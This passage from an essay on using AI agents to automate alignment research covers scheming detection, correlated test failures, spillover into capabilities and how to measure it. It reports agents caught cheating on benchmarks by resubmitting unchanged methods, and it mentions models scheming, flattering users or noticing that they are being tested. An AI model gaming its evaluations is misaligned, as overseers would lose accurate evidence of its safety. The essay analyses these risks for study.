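Under one plan, each generation of AI would help people align the next and judge whether it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. This requires judgements that experts often get wrong, such as how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. A mistake in capabilities research usually shows up when the new model scores badly, but a mistake in alignment research may show up only after people have deployed a dangerous model.

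Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", and the model would learn from the name that it was being tested. Agents could also produce more research than reviewers can handle, and some of their arguments might be too difficult for any person to follow.

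Combining evidence from several tests is a further problem. Suppose a company runs ten tests, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all ten is about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would then pass every one. The chance of passing all ten is now about 10%, or 100 times as high, even though each test is a reasonable piece of research. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training and blind spots.

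Errors like these raise the ratio of harm to benefit. If the harm from spillover is 15% of the research's apparent benefit, and only a third of the apparent progress is real, the harm is 45% of the real benefit. False confidence does further harm, which A × B × C leaves out.

There are two main ways to train agents for such judgements. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. This is hard to confirm, because it would require checking the difficult tasks too. Researchers might address this by understanding how skills carry over well enough to predict it, an idea for which Bowkis and colleagues cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also helped inspire the plan they examine. The other approach is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones. But methods such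 as debate were not designed to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. A manager also has to guard against hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at judging it. Shah thinks the risk is more severe with AI but that the overall approach is the same. The comparison is weaker if a company uses 10,000 copies of one agent rather than a varied group, because the copies may all make the same mistake.

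Chen and colleagues accept the argument for open-ended research but think the problems they studied are safer to automate, because benchmarks decide whether a method works. A monitor still caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor would have missed any cheating that looked legitimate, so the true rate could be higher.

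Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try many ideas because testing each one took only about half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If an experiment takes two days, an agent could run nearly 100 of the short ones in the same time. Agents would then speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research on such failures, even if they worked as well as people.

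### Making AI better at alignment research

Some safety researchers want to improve the abilities that alignment research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning and judgement about questions with no agreed answer. They argue that handing over alignment research to less capable systems is safer, so it would help if AI developed these abilities before it became very capable in general. This goes further than accepting some spillover from safety research, because improving a capability is the purpose of the work.

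Critics reply that poor judgement on unclear questions also holds back capabilities research. An AI system that can reason well about untested ideas might invent a better network design or training method. Techniques also spread beyond their first use. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a simple way to get better answers, worked on many kinds of problem and helped to inspire today's reasoning models. Faster capabilities progress would also leave less time for projects that agents cannot speed up much, such as passing laws.

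The critics also doubt that the main obstacle is models' lack of ability. Current models can be dishonest and flatter their users, and nobody should rely on alignment research from a model they don't trust, however capable it is. The critics think working on those faults would help at least as much as making models more capable, and carry less risk.

Supporters answer that a skill can be narrower than this suggests. A model trained to speak a rare language could do mathematics in that language without becoming better at mathematics. Similarly, a model may already reason well in general but reason poorly about philosophy because it has had little practice. Supporters therefore prefer building collections of philosophical examples to inventing general training methods. They also point out that AI companies already spend enormous sums on general reasoning, so a small safety group is unlikely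 to add much. Some worry more about abilities that companies are not trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that keep AI under control.

Critics find it odd to expect quick progress in philosophy if the easy gains in capabilities are gone, since the two are closely related. Supporters can answer this objection only if companies have neglected philosophy and it overlaps little with AI research. Researchers can test the overlap by training a model on philosophical examples and measuring how much it improves at philosophy and at designing AI experiments. If it improves by 20 points at philosophy and one point at designing experiments, the supporters are probably right about that set of examples. The result would be weaker evidence about a new training technique, which others could apply to any subject.

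### What a company would need to record

Neither of Anthropic's studies measured spillover, but a company that runs its own agents could collect most of the necessary data with little effort. It would first record how many agent hours and how much computing power go to alignment and to capabilities, and what the alignment resources would otherwise have been used for. A total such as Anthropic's 26% does not show this split. The company should also state each project's purpose before it begins, so that nobody can relabel the project after seeing the results.

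Every promising method would then need capability tests that look for gains as well as losses and are much larger than those in the August study. The company would need about 8,000 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change from a score of 70%. It could use fewer if it compared the two versions question by question. It should include tests of research and programming, and estimate whether the method would lead to an earlier product release.

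Next, the company would log each time a capabilities team used a method, dataset or tool from the alignment agents. It could follow the rules for documented use in the protocol for published research, using complete internal records instead of citations and interviews.

A company that uses AI agents for alignment research could measure counterfactual delay by experiment. If the agents produced 200 findings, the company could share a random 100 with its capabilities teams and withhold the others for six months. If the teams used 12 of the shared findings and independently came up with nine of the withheld ones, sharing would have made a difference for only about three in every 100 findings within that time. An experiment of this size would give only a rough estimate.

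The company would also have to find out how much of the safety progress was real. It could retest each method on larger models and after further training. It could also ask outside experts to look for errors in a random sample of the research, and plant some errors to see what share the experts catch.

Suppose that in one month the agents appear to advance safety research by ten days, that 60% of this survives retesting, and that their work also brings capabilities forward by half a day. The benefit is then six days of safety research. If one day of capabilities progress does as much harm as ten days of safety research does good (C = 10), the harm is equivalent to five days, and the work is slightly better than nothing. If C is 15, the harm is equivalent to seven and a half days, and the work does more harm than good. The company's records could narrow down every number here except C, which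 depends on how dangerous the next models are and on what the rest of the world would do with more time.
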